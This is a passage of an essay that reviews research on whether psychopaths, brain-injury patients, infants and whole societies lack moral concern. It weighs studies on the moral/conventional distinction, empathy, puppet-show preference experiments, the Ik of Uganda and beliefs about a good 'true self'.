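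The study became famous among philosophers, but Sackris finds it weak. Blair identified the psychopaths from their files and left out four of the checklist's items. Their average adjusted score was 31.6, so some of them may have been below 30. Only six of the ten failed to draw the distinction the way the other men did. Sackris also points out that men hoping to leave a secure hospital have good reason to sound strict. The comparison group had the same reason, though, so this explains the result only if psychopaths are keener to make a good impression, which is quite plausible, since manipulativeness is on the checklist.

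In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl changed the test so that prisoners could not do well by calling every act morally wrong. They gave 109 prisoners a list of sixteen acts and told them that eight were morally wrong, meaning wrong even if no rule or law forbade them. Prisoners with high total scores for psychopathy did about as well as those with low scores. Performance varied somewhat with intelligence and with scores on certain parts of the checklist, but the researchers concluded that nobody had yet shown that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

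Sackris says that every later attempt to reproduce Blair's finding has failed. One of the studies he lists used a different kind of test, but the original result is still weak evidence.

The revised test also has a drawback, because a prisoner can do well just by knowing which acts other people regard as morally wrong. A man with no moral concepts of his own could sort the sixteen acts correctly by using "wrong" in what R. M. Hare called the inverted-commas sense, to mean only what others call wrong. The result suggests that psychopaths are not confused about morality, but it does not establish that they make moral judgements themselves.

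### Knowing without caring

"Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care", a 2010 study by Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser, compared how psychopathic offenders, other offenders and people with no criminal record judged dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. In a well-known pair of examples, you can save five people from a runaway trolley either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think the push is worse. All three groups showed the same pattern, judging physical harms like the push less permissible than impersonal ones.

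The experiment supports only the first half of the study's title, that psychopaths know right from wrong. It measured participants' moral judgments, and the researchers inferred from how psychopaths behave elsewhere that these men didn't care. But people who behave badly may still care to some degree, so these men may have been immoral rather than amoral.

Other studies of dilemmas did find differences. Among 208 American undergraduates, those who described themselves as more psychopathic were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. To find the overall pattern in the conflicting results, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 participants. Some used dilemmas, and others used questionnaires based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which measure whether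 people decide moral questions by appeal to self-interest, social expectations or general principles.

The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. About 2% of the variation in people's answers went with their psychopathy scores. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for moral reasoning. Individual studies ranged from −0.41, where more psychopathic people gave more conventional or more advanced answers, to 0.67. Published studies averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03. That gap could be due to chance, but the true correlation may be weaker than 0.14. Marshall and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people do not have a pronounced and general moral deficit.

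In 2020, Rasmus Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths reviewed about 25 years of research and concluded that clinically diagnosed psychopaths appear to be as capable of making moral judgements as anyone else.

Dilemmas are a crude measure of this ability, because researchers count a willingness to push the large man as a sign of abnormal judgement. A committed utilitarian, who thinks we should always bring about the best overall result, would push him for moral reasons. Someone who sees nothing much wrong with killing would push him too. Researchers use a newer method, the CNI model, to try to tell these two people apart. They present several versions of each dilemma, varying whether the act does more good than harm and whether a moral rule forbids or requires it. The utilitarian's answers will change with the consequences, while the other person's will change less than most people's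 when the rule requires the act instead of forbidding it.

According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research using this method, people with higher psychopathy scores are reliably less sensitive to moral rules. In some studies they were also less sensitive to consequences, which one would not expect of utilitarians. In a separate analysis of questionnaires about what people consider relevant to right and wrong, Marshall and colleagues found that people with higher scores gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and fairness (−0.17). So psychopathic traits seem to go with caring less about some moral considerations, but the differences are of degree, and most of these participants were students, online workers or other members of the public.

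It also matters whether researchers ask people what is acceptable or what they would do. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) report that people with more psychopathic traits differed in what they said they would do, but not in what they judged acceptable. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, an article on the different parts of psychopathy, cites this and a similar result as support for the view that psychopathic people can tell right from wrong but are not sufficiently motivated to act on it. This is the best experimental evidence for knowing without caring. But the participants were about a hundred French students predicting what they would do in emergencies that hardly anyone ever faces, and the results suggest a weaker link between judgement and choice, not the absence of one.

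### Is empathy what is missing?

Blair's explanation of psychopathy starts with how children react to other people's distress. Most children dislike seeing somebody cry, so they come to dislike the acts that cause it. A child who didn't react this way could learn that adults forbid both hitting and talking in class, but he couldn't feel the difference between them.

In 1997 Blair and three colleagues tested this idea by measuring how much people's skin sweated, a sign of emotional arousal, while they looked at pictures. Eighteen psychopathic prisoners reacted less than other prisoners to crying faces, but they reacted normally to threats such as a shark's mouth and a coiled snake. This suggests that they were less affected by other people's distress but could still be frightened for themselves, so their emotions were not dull in general.

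The deficit might be narrower still. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, argue that most research has asked about physical harm, which is a poor stand-in for emotional distress. In their three studies, psychopathy affected people's judgements about frightening others but had little effect on their judgements about physically hurting them. This might explain why so many studies found no deficit, since dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a bridge are about physical harm.

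A 2025 review by Larsen, Griffiths, Jalava and Sonya McLaren casts doubt on the whole explanation. It covered 66 studies of empathy in a total of 5,711 people who had been through Hare's assessment. The studies used empathy questionnaires and tests of recognising emotions in faces. Palo Alto University reports that about 89% of the studies' 1,672 results showed no statistically significant relationship between psychopathy and empathy. The reviewers found little evidence that psychopathic people have a different capacity for empathy.

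Counting results in this way can mislead, because a study too small to detect a difference will report no significant difference even if there is one. If there were no real differences, about 5% of the results, or 84, would be significant by chance at the usual threshold, but the reviewers counted 182. On the other hand, larger studies should be better at detecting a real difference, and they had proportionally fewer significant results than the small ones. The reviewers could not combine the results into a single estimate because more than a third of the studies left out the necessary statistics. A skilled torturer might also do very well on the test, since someone can name the emotion in a photograph without caring that the person feels it.

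In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025) extends the criticism to the diagnosis itself. He calls psychopathy a "zombie idea", one that keeps attracting researchers although the evidence has refuted it. He says researchers have never documented a clear case of a person who fits all the common descriptions, and points out that people who have empathy can seem to lack it. For example, a clinician who has just read a file full of a man's assaults may well think he feels nothing for his victims.

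In The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’?* (2025), the forensic psychologist Henry Richards says that Larsen glosses over a lot of nuance and offers no good alternative account of why a few people commit so many crimes. Larsen's claim that research has never supported any of the common beliefs also seems too strong, given the findings about moral rules and concern for harm. But he can still accept that some people are unusually callous. His most important claim here is that nobody has reliably identified a person with no moral concern at all, and none of the studies described here contradicts it.

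### Reasoning, rules and melodies

Some philosophers think psychopaths' main problem is with reasoning. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that a lack of empathy can't explain amorality, because many autistic people find it hard to tell what others feel and still care very much about doing right. They may work out how to treat people by thinking about rules and reasons, much as Kant would recommend. Kennett concluded that psychopaths, unlike these autistic people, lack a concern to act on reasons. One can reply that an autistic woman who misses a friend's distress may be very upset when she finds out, in which case she has the kind of empathy that matters most for morality.

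Heidi Maibom argued in 2005 that psychopaths are bad at practical reasoning of every sort. They have unrealistic aims, drop their plans, and fail to take the steps that their own goals require. If she is right, they fail to meet moral demands partly because they are bad at reasoning about what to do. A card game that Joseph Newman and colleagues used in 1987 illustrates the problem. Players won money on nine of the first ten cards, but the odds got worse with every ten cards. Psychopathic prisoners kept playing long after the game had stopped paying. When they had to wait five seconds after each card and could see a record of their results, they stopped at about the same point as the other prisoners.

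The game suggests that psychopaths can reason about their interests but often don't pause to do so. This failure does not explain their morals very well, because gamblers and heavy drinkers make the same sort of mistake, and many of them feel terrible about what they have done to their families. Hume's sensible knave, by contrast, plans carefully and has no scruples. Bad reasoning may therefore explain much of the recklessness that the checklist measures, but little of the callousness.

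Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, doubts that we can separate what psychopaths understand from what they feel. She defends a view she finds in the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, that seeing what morality requires takes loving attention to other people. Denham imagines someone who can see pictures only as lines and patches of colour. With a long enough rule book, he could work out that a certain arrangement of lines depicts a tree. Similarly, someone who can't hear harmony could learn that certain notes sound consonant together. Both might answer correctly every time without seeing the tree or hearing the chord.

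Small children go through a similar stage with morality. A boy may conclude that he has been naughty because he made the baby cry, but not see the crying as a reason to stop. Denham thinks that mature moral understanding requires at least some judgements that come from being affected by other people's needs, and that such judgements always carry some motivation. A psychopath might apply moral words correctly but only by following rules.

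Blair and the philosopher Shaun Nichols disagree, because they think psychopaths know what other people feel but have no desire to do anything about it. Denham calls this desiderative egocentrism. She contrasts it with mindreading egocentrism, in which a person can't identify some state of mind in others, and she argues that psychopaths' deficits are partly cognitive.

The finding that psychopathy affects judgements about causing fear gives Denham some support, but the 2025 review counts against her, because it covered tests of recognising emotions and mostly found no deficit. She could reply that a psychopath could name emotions correctly by following a rule book. That reply is fair, but it makes her view hard to test, because no number of correct answers could then show that a psychopath understands. This resembles the dispute over Smith's blind woman who names colours by touch, though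 Denham gives a clearer account than Smith of what the amoralist might be missing.

### Damage to the front of the brain

Brain injuries are another way to test whether knowledge of right and wrong can survive without motivation. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps people weigh outcomes when they make decisions. The most famous person with damage to this region is Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an explosion that drove an iron rod through his skull in 1848. According to some partly anecdotal reports, he changed from dependable to disrespectful and irresponsible.

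The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied modern patients with similar injuries and called their condition "acquired sociopathy". One of them, whom he called Elliot, had been a successful businessman and a good husband until surgeons removed a brain tumour. Afterwards he lost his job, savings and marriage through foolish decisions. His intelligence was intact, and he did well in an interview about moral dilemmas.

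Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that such patients refute internalism. They learned moral words like everyone else, used them for decades, and still apply them correctly, so it is implausible that they no longer understand them. Yet their behaviour suggests that their moral judgements no longer move them, and their skin does not show the usual reaction to disturbing pictures. They are better evidence than psychopaths in one respect, because nobody can object that they never acquired moral concepts.

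Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied in 2008 that the tests asked patients about other people in imaginary situations. Internalism is most plausible for a person's judgement about what she herself ought to do here and now. Elliot listed many sensible ways to deal with a social problem, then said he still wouldn't know what to do. He seems to have failed to reach a judgement, rather than reached one and been unmoved by it. The skin measurements are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the reactions returned when patients had to say aloud what was in the pictures.

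Conditional internalists can accept Roskies's account, since a person with a damaged brain does not count as normal. There is also evidence that the patients' judgements do change. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that six such patients were unusually willing to approve of directly harming one person to save others.

Injuries in early childhood seem to have a different effect. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and others described two young adults whose injuries to this part of the brain occurred before they were sixteen months old. They had grown up in stable homes with well-behaved siblings, but they lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike Elliot, they also did badly on tests of moral reasoning, and reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment. Adults with the injury apparently keep most of what they have learned about morality, whereas these two may never have learned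 it. Two patients are too few to establish this, but their cases suggest that a child may need certain emotional reactions to learn what moral words mean, even if an adult can keep using those words without them.

Brain-imaging studies give little support to the idea that psychopathy is a milder or inborn version of the same damage. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 such studies to see whether psychopathy goes with differences in this area and two neighbouring ones. Of 1,573 statistical tests, 85.4% found no significant relationship, and the positive findings were scattered over different spots. The review also notes that patients with these injuries rarely have the full set of psychopathic traits. Larsen, Griffiths and Jalava co-wrote both this review and the one on empathy, so the two are not wholly independent.

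To explain why the searches fail, Sackris argues that if the brain has no separate faculty for moral judgement, no illness could remove moral judgement and leave the rest of a person's thinking intact. But a person can lack a particular concern without lacking a faculty. Some people don't care about football, for example, and nobody thinks they lack a separate faculty for it. Sackris argues more persuasively that if psychopaths' feelings were too faint for anything to move them, they would also have trouble choosing clothes or lunch.

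### The nearest of the four finders

In the popular imagination, a psychopath is an amoralist who knows that he should return the wallet and doesn't care. People with high checklist scores come closer to this finder than to the other three, since they generally know which acts are wrong and some seem to give that knowledge unusually little weight. But the amoralist has no moral motivation at all, and the studies report only averages and small differences, which don't show that anyone lacks it completely. No one seems to have tested whether a prisoner would return an empty wallet when its owner's letterbox was within reach. Most people with high scores are probably immoral in the ordinary way, with a weaker conscience and a stronger liking for risk than most people have.

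If Denham is right, some psychopaths are more like the finder who has no moral concepts and knows only what other people call wrong. The two patients with childhood injuries perhaps fit this description best, though even they could talk about rules and punishments. Elliot is the best candidate for an amoralist, if Roskies is right that he still made moral judgements. None of these people resembles the finder who learned all her morality from other people, because she cares about doing right. The card players don't much resemble the finder with no preference for good reasoning, since they wanted to win and played better once they had time to think.

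Denham retells the psychologist Elton McNeil's account of his friend Dan, who was popular and successful in the media. As a teenager, Dan went to his best friend's funeral, where everyone else was crying, and realised that he felt nothing. That night he decided that he wouldn't miss his parents if they died either, and went to sleep. If Dan described himself accurately, he lacked attachment as well as guilt, like Ruth after she stopped loving her daughter. But he also lied constantly and thought very highly of himself, and he may have enjoyed telling a psychologist that he needed nobody.

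## Are people born preferring right to wrong?

The wallet finder who learned all her morality was born with no preference for right over wrong. Whether that makes her unusual depends on whether most babies already prefer kindness. Babies can't say what they think, so psychologists show them short puppet plays and watch which character they reach for afterwards.

### Helpers and hinderers

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported the best-known of these experiments in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). Babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and fail. Sometimes a triangle pushed the climber to the top, and sometimes a square pushed it back down. The babies could then reach for either shape. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. If babies chose at random, at least 26 out of 28 would pick the helper in only about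 one experiment in 660,000.

Medical Xpress (2007) reports that a second experiment ruled out the possibility that babies just like things that push upwards, and that a third added a neutral character. Babies of both ages preferred the helper to the neutral character and the neutral character to the hinderer, so they seemed both to like helping and to dislike hindering.

Damian Scarf and colleagues suggested in 2012 that babies may instead have chosen the helper because they enjoyed seeing the climber bounce when it reached the top of the hill. When Scarf's team made the climber bounce at the bottom, babies tended to choose the hinderer. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) replied that the climber's eyes mattered more, because they showed where it wanted to go. In Hamlin's experiments, babies preferred the helper when the climber gazed up the hill towards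 its goal.

Other laboratories have had trouble getting the basic result. In a related puppet show from 2011, one puppet tries to open a box with a toy inside, a second helps, and a third gets in the way. Hamlin and Wynn found that 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) failed to reproduce this in two attempts, each with a different group of experimenters. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and only 16 of the 32 babies reached for the helper. However, these babies were older than Hamlin's and watched animated videos.

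*Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, by Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, reports a much larger test by ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same experiment on infants and pool the results. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies, and the analysis included 567 of them, aged from five and a half to ten and a half months. Of those who saw the climber, 49.34% preferred the helper. The others saw characters push a lifeless object up or down the hill, and 55.85% of them preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%. Lucca and her colleagues, who included Hamlin, concluded that the preference may be weaker than earlier work suggested, may develop later, or may not exist.

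Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian combined the earlier experiments in 2018 and estimated that about two in three babies choose the helpful character. About 300 babies in the ManyBabies study saw the climber, so the study would almost certainly have detected a preference that strong. Researchers tend to publish successes more readily than failures, which may have inflated the earlier estimate.

The new result has limits too. The researchers had to leave out 451 babies, and they tested only the hill. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, a later study, used a scene with a ball, measured where babies looked instead of what they reached for, and found that they looked more at the helper. The 2007 result is also unlikely to be luck, so something about the original show may have drawn babies to the helper, although nobody has established what. Babies may have some preference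 for helpers, but the evidence no longer supports the confident claim that they have it at six months.

### Looking for a useful partner

Even a real preference for helpers might have little to do with morality. The 2007 paper points out that all social animals benefit from being able to tell those who may help them from those who may harm them. In Live Science's *Babies Judge Character Well*, Hamlin said her team wanted to know whether babies could detect who might not cooperate. An employer reading references may likewise hire an honest cashier to avoid losing money, without caring about honesty for its own sake.

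The original team, quoted by the science journalist Jason Goldman, answers that the babies were judging as unaffected third parties, since they had never dealt with the characters and gained nothing from what happened on the hill. The team considers this one crucial part of real moral judgement. It distinguishes these babies from a baby who likes whoever feeds her, but a bystander can also be looking for a partner. Someone who sees a stranger help a neighbour carry a sofa learns that the stranger might help him too.

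If babies are looking for allies, they should care who receives the help. In 2013 Hamlin and colleagues had babies choose between green beans and crackers, then showed them puppets that shared their taste or didn't. Nine- and fourteen-month-olds preferred characters who mistreated the puppet with the other taste. In 2011 Hamlin's team had also found that eight-month-olds preferred a puppet who was unkind to one that had hindered another. This looks more like a sense that wrongdoers deserve punishment, although the babies may just have liked the enemy of someone they disliked. Both experiments used puppet shows similar to ones other laboratories have struggled to reproduce, so neither is strong evidence.

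In 2018 Christopher Krupenye and Brian Hare found that bonobos who watched similar scenes preferred the hinderer, perhaps because they took pushing others around as a sign of high rank. The bonobos were also unaffected third parties, but it would be odd to say they morally preferred wrong to right.

### What might be innate

Babies' choices could show at most an early ingredient of morality. The larger dispute is over what in human nature leads nearly everyone to form moral opinions.

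Marc Hauser and John Mikhail think people are born with a moral faculty, which they compare to the innate grammar that Noam Chomsky proposed to explain how children learn to speak. Speakers follow grammatical rules they can't state, and people seem to follow moral rules in a similar way. For example, many people who judge pushing the man off the footbridge to be worse than diverting the trolley find it hard to explain why. Mikhail thinks the mind automatically sorts what someone does into ends, means and side effects, then applies rules such as a ban on battery, which is deliberately striking or handling a person without consent. The push uses battery as a means, while the diversion causes a death as a side effect. Mikhail argues that children draw distinctions like these too early, and with too little instruction, to have learned them.

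One objection is that children get plenty of moral instruction. Parents often ignore a toddler's bad grammar, but they rarely ignore it when he hits his sister. Children may also be able to work out fairly subtle rules from a few examples, as Shaun Nichols and colleagues argued in 2016. Suppose a boy has heard five scoldings, all for causing harm, and wonders whether the rule also forbids letting harm happen. If it did, we might expect about half the scoldings he hears to be for letting harm happen, so the probability that all five would be for causing it is (½)⁵, or 1/32. If the rule forbids only causing harm, the probability is 1. If he began by thinking the two rules equally likely, he should now favour the narrower one by 32 to 1. A child who is good at noticing coincidences could therefore learn the rule without being born knowing that causing harm differs from allowing it.

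Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006 that people have an innate, general capacity for norms. With one part of the mind, people work out the rules of those around them from what others do and complain about. Another part makes them want to follow those rules for their own sake, and makes them angry with people who break them. The rules can be about almost anything. This would explain why every known society has rules that its members enforce, and why those rules vary so much. The proposal also fits a 2008 experiment in which Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues showed three-year-olds how to play a made-up game. When a puppet played it differently, the children protested, even though the puppet had harmed nobody.

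Edouard Machery agrees that people evolved to have norms, but he thinks morality is a historical invention. In his view, only some peoples invented the idea that certain norms are moral and have a special authority that table manners lack, just as all peoples have language but only some invented writing. Part of his evidence is that words like "ought" seem to exist in every language, but many languages have no word that separates moral norms from the rest.

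Small children think hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it. This seems to count against Machery, because it suggests that they separate moral rules from other rules without much help. But adults don't always treat harmful acts this way. In 2007 Daniel Kelly, Stich and others asked people about an officer who whips a drunken sailor. Far more of them accepted the whipping if they were told it happened three hundred years ago, when the law allowed it, than if they were told it happened today. The line between moral and other rules may therefore be less sharp, and less natural, than the research on children suggests.

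### A child without moral teaching

These views make different predictions about a girl whose family feeds her and talks to her but never praises, blames or sets rules for anyone. If Hauser and Mikhail are right, she will probably think it is wrong when she first sees one person hit another for no reason. She may need some experience to get started, just as a child learns no language if nobody around her uses one, but nobody will have to tell her that hitting is wrong.

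If Sripada and Stich are right, she can learn norms but has none around her to learn. If she moves to a village at six, she will pick up its rules and start to mind when people break them. If the village had rules only about food and dress, she would follow them for their own sake but might still be amoral, giving no weight to whether she had wronged anybody.

Machery can agree with most of this, but he would add that even a village with rules against cruelty might not give her the idea of a specifically moral rule. Villagers who refrain from cruelty because they think they ought to are still not amoral. They give weight to right and wrong, even if they class cruelty with eating forbidden food. So Machery could be right about the history of morality even if no society of amoral people ever existed. All of these views are about what human beings have by nature, so none of them implies that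 a mind must have moral concern to count as a mind.

No one could ethically raise a child without human contact to test this, and the nearest real cases are hard to interpret. In 1800 a boy of about twelve, later called Victor, came out of the woods in Aveyron, France, where he had apparently lived alone for years. A doctor, Jean Itard, took charge of his education. To find out whether Victor had a sense of justice, Itard punished him for doing a task correctly by dragging him towards a dark closet. Victor fought back and bit him, and Itard was delighted because he took this as evidence that Victor did. But after several years of Itard's rewards and punishments, Victor had learned what Itard usually punished. He might also have bitten Itard just because he was being dragged, as an animal might.

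### Sixty societies

If morality depended entirely on upbringing, whole peoples might never have developed it. In 1690 John Locke claimed that almost every moral rule is rejected by some society. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the opposite claim. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, so they predicted that people everywhere would regard seven kinds of cooperative behaviour as good.

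They used an archive of anthropologists' writing and chose 60 societies from around the world. For each society, the archive had at least 1,200 pages, and at least one ethnographer who knew the local language had stayed for more than a year. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics, norms and related subjects. Coders recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. They found 962 such judgements, and in 961 of them the behaviour was considered good.

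| Behaviour | Societies where the coders found it praised (of 60) | Paragraphs praising it |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 218 |
| Helping kin | 47 | 214 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 127 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 151 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 133 |
| Being brave | 32 | 101 |
| Dividing disputed goods | 9 | 17 |

The one exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. One ethnographer wrote that the Chuuk admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anybody. In seven other paragraphs, ethnographers reported that the Chuuk thought well of respecting property. Curry and colleagues suggest that respect for toughness outweighed respect for property in this case. That may be true, but it is hard to see what would refute a theory that can explain exceptions this way. Bloom raises a similar worry in a comment published with the study.

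The average society had evidence for between four and five of the seven behaviours, and only nine societies had any for dividing disputed goods, so the figure of 961 out of 962 does not mean that nearly every society praised all seven. Many of the gaps may come from incomplete records, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to have evidence for more of the behaviours. The coders also used a strict definition of dividing disputed goods, which excluded general sharing. One coder, who did not know the hypothesis, had at first counted many cases of sharing, and the three coders agreed on this behaviour only after discussing it.

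The study used a very broad definition of "moral". A behaviour counted as morally good if a paragraph described it as right, virtuous, a duty or a norm, and even a mention of "property rights" was enough. Curry and colleagues quote a complaint by Machery and Ron Mallon that researchers had not shown that norms with the distinctive features of moral norms exist in many cultures. The coding doesn't resolve this complaint, because it treats all norms as moral norms, and the word "moral" may have come from the anthropologist rather than the people being described. Bloom asks why cooperation should be a matter of duty and virtue when people could just like it, as they like ice cream. The same question applies to babies who reach for the helper.

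The coders did not systematically record indifference either, although Curry and colleagues say that they would have noticed any explicit cases and that there were none. Their findings are good evidence that societies everywhere tend to approve of cooperation, and they make an entire society without anything like morality look unlikely. They don't show that the approval is innate. Dennett once remarked that hunters everywhere throw their spears pointed end first, and that nobody needs a gene to explain this. The findings also don't show whether every member of a society cares about the rules that the society accepts.

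### The Ik of Uganda

In the early 1970s many readers believed that the anthropologist Colin Turnbull had found a society without morality. He had lived among the Ik, a small ethnic group in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda, between 1964 and 1967. In *The Mountain People* (1972) he described them as loveless, mean and extremely selfish, and reported that they abandoned children. He found their way of life so repugnant that he recommended rounding them up and scattering them around Uganda in groups of about ten, without regard to kinship, so that their culture would die out. The Royal Shakespeare Company performed a play based on the book, and Richard Dawkins used the Ik's selfishness to illustrate how much human cultures differ.

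Later visitors described the Ik differently. The linguist Bernd Heine worked among them in 1983 and wrote that he sometimes felt he was dealing with an entirely different people. *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues, 2020) describes fieldwork Cathryn Townsend did between 2016 and 2018. She saw households share food, water, beer and money from day to day. The Ik have a saying that it is good to share, and they think people should share more in the dry season, when stored food runs low. They also believe they should take in any Ik who badly needs a home. One community had permanently accepted a widow and her baby from the Turkana, a neighbouring people who often raid the Ik.

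To compare the Ik with other peoples, Townsend asked 120 adults to play the Dictator Game. Each received 2,000 Ugandan shillings, about a day's wage, in twenty coins and decided how much to give to an anonymous member of the community. Thirty played the plain version and gave away 23.33% on average. The others were told that the recipient was in need, answered questions about whether earth spirits punish people who don't share, or both. Only players who got both gave significantly more than those in the plain version. The average across all four versions was about 30%.

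Townsend and colleagues conclude that the Ik are about as generous as other people. In the plain game, the Ik gave an average of 23.33%, noticeably less than the 35.4% average in 17 comparable studies of other societies. Their average falls within the range expected for a new society based on those studies, but that range, 18.9% to 51.9%, is wide enough to include a fairly stingy people. The most common gift across the four versions was nothing. On the other hand, cash is scarce in Ik County and people may need it for medical treatment, and the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, who share constantly in ordinary life, also give rather little in this game.

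The sayings and customs of the Ik are better evidence of moral concern than the experiment, because they show that the Ik have ideas about what people owe one another. Giving coins to a stranger does not prove moral concern, especially if the giver has just been thinking about vengeful spirits. The experiment is still evidence against Turnbull's claim that the Ik's whole culture taught them to be selfish.

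Drought and famine struck the Ik in 1965 and 1966, and several of the children and old people Turnbull knew died. Townsend and colleagues don't accuse him of inventing what he saw, but they think hunger left the Ik physically unable to cooperate, and that sharing returned when there was food. They point out that some people ate human flesh during the Irish famine of the 1840s, yet no one says Irish culture encourages cannibalism.

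Even if Turnbull described the Ik accurately, they were not necessarily amoral. Starving people may do things they think are terrible, and a man who hides his food from hungry neighbours may do so because he believes they have a claim to it.

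## Why do people assume that others are good deep down?

Townsend and colleagues had evidence for blaming the Ik's selfishness on hunger, because the Ik shared again when they had food. But people often explain one another's behavior this way without such evidence. If a man behaves badly, they suppose that something led him astray, and if he reforms, they suppose that his real character has come out. This habit may make an amoral mind hard to believe in, because such a mind has no underlying goodness.

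### Omar changes his ways

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) had each participant read twelve stories about someone who changed. In four the person became morally better, in four the person became morally worse, and in four only a preference changed. In one story, a man called Omar used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect. Other participants read the reverse, in which he used to treat them with respect and now mistreats them. Participants were asked whether the change was caused by Omar's true self ("the deepest, most essential aspect of his being"), his surface self (what he had learned from society or other people), or neither.

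The 130 participants in the first study were more likely to see the true self in a change for the better than in a change for the worse. Both versions of Omar's story contain the same two ways of behaving, so readers of either could have concluded that he was cruel deep down, or that they couldn't tell. Instead, they mostly thought the kinder behaviour reflected who he really was.

Which behaviour counts as better depends on the reader. Another story was about a man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but wanted to sleep with other men. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to see the desire as part of his true self, while conservatives were more likely to see the belief that way. People apparently assigned whichever one they approved of to his true self, rather than following a rule that feelings are deeper than opinions.

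The researchers made Omar up, so the results are evidence only about his readers, who learned two facts about him and assumed the rest.

Lee and Feldman have since repeated the work under a plan that reviewers assessed before data collection began. *Reply to decision letter #174* records that the reviewers asked at that stage whether questions about a "true self" measure what they are meant to. The later *Reply to decision letter #372* reports support for Lee and Feldman's first hypothesis, and that participants saw less of the true self in neutral changes than in good or bad ones. So even a moral change for the worse seems to reveal more about someone than a new taste in music does.

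### Misanthropes, an assassin and four countries

These results may only reflect the optimism of the American participants. To test this, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes*, had 280 Americans read either six stories of moral improvement or six of moral decline. Some participants predicted whether the character would go back to his old ways, and others rated how far he was now being true to the deepest aspects of his being. To measure how little faith they had in others, the participants also rated their agreement with statements such as the claim that people will take advantage of you if you don't watch yourself.

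The more misanthropic participants were, the more they expected reformed characters to relapse. But misanthropy made no detectable difference to their ratings of the true self. Even the 39 most misanthropic people who answered that question gave an average rating of 5.92 out of 9 to characters who had improved, and only 4.10 to characters who had got worse. They seem to have thought that people are good deep down but will still behave badly.

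"Being true to yourself" is usually praise, so participants may simply have disliked saying it of a man who had begun to mistreat minorities. A second experiment avoided the phrase. One of its stories was about John, a professional assassin. In one version, John decides to look for peaceful work, but the next day the money tempts him into killing again. In the other, he decides to go on killing, but the next day he is overcome by the feeling that killing is wrong and looks for peaceful work. John goes against his decision both times, yet people are much more willing to call him weak-willed when he kills. The gap was nearly four points on a seven-point scale among the 29 most misanthropic participants who judged his will or that of a robber in a similar story.

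*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) argues that people judge such cases differently because they think the good impulse comes from the agent's true self. On this view, people don't call John weak-willed for giving up killing because they think he is doing what he truly wants. That may be right, but "weak-willed" is also a criticism, and people may not want to criticise a man for giving up murder.

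De Freitas and colleagues then gave the original twelve stories to 133 people in the United States, 266 in Colombia, 170 in Singapore and 143 in Russia. They excluded 161 of the 712 for failing an attention check, including 40% of the Singaporeans. In every country, people credited the true self with more of the good changes than of the bad ones, and this gap did not differ detectably between countries.

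The countries did differ in how they explained the good changes. Out of four improvements, Americans credited an average of 2.51 to the true self, Russians 2.15, Singaporeans 1.77 and Colombians 1.68. So on average, Singaporeans and Colombians credited most improvements to something else. They still thought goodness was more likely than badness to come from deep inside a person, but this is a weaker belief than that everybody is good deep down. The participants outside the United States were all recruited at universities, and De Freitas and colleagues would like to see tests among hunter-gatherers and herders. *Nina Strohminger's response* answers several commentators who question how far the idea of a true self extends across cultures.

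### Losing one's morals and losing oneself

People assume that the true self is good, and they also treat morality as central to who someone is. In *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman review studies in which participants imagine that someone has lost a mental capacity and judge how much he is still the same person. Participants think that losing moral capacities changes who someone is more than losing memories, perception or preferences does. Hindus in India and Tibetan Buddhists also rank moral traits first, although these Buddhists explicitly deny that there is a self.

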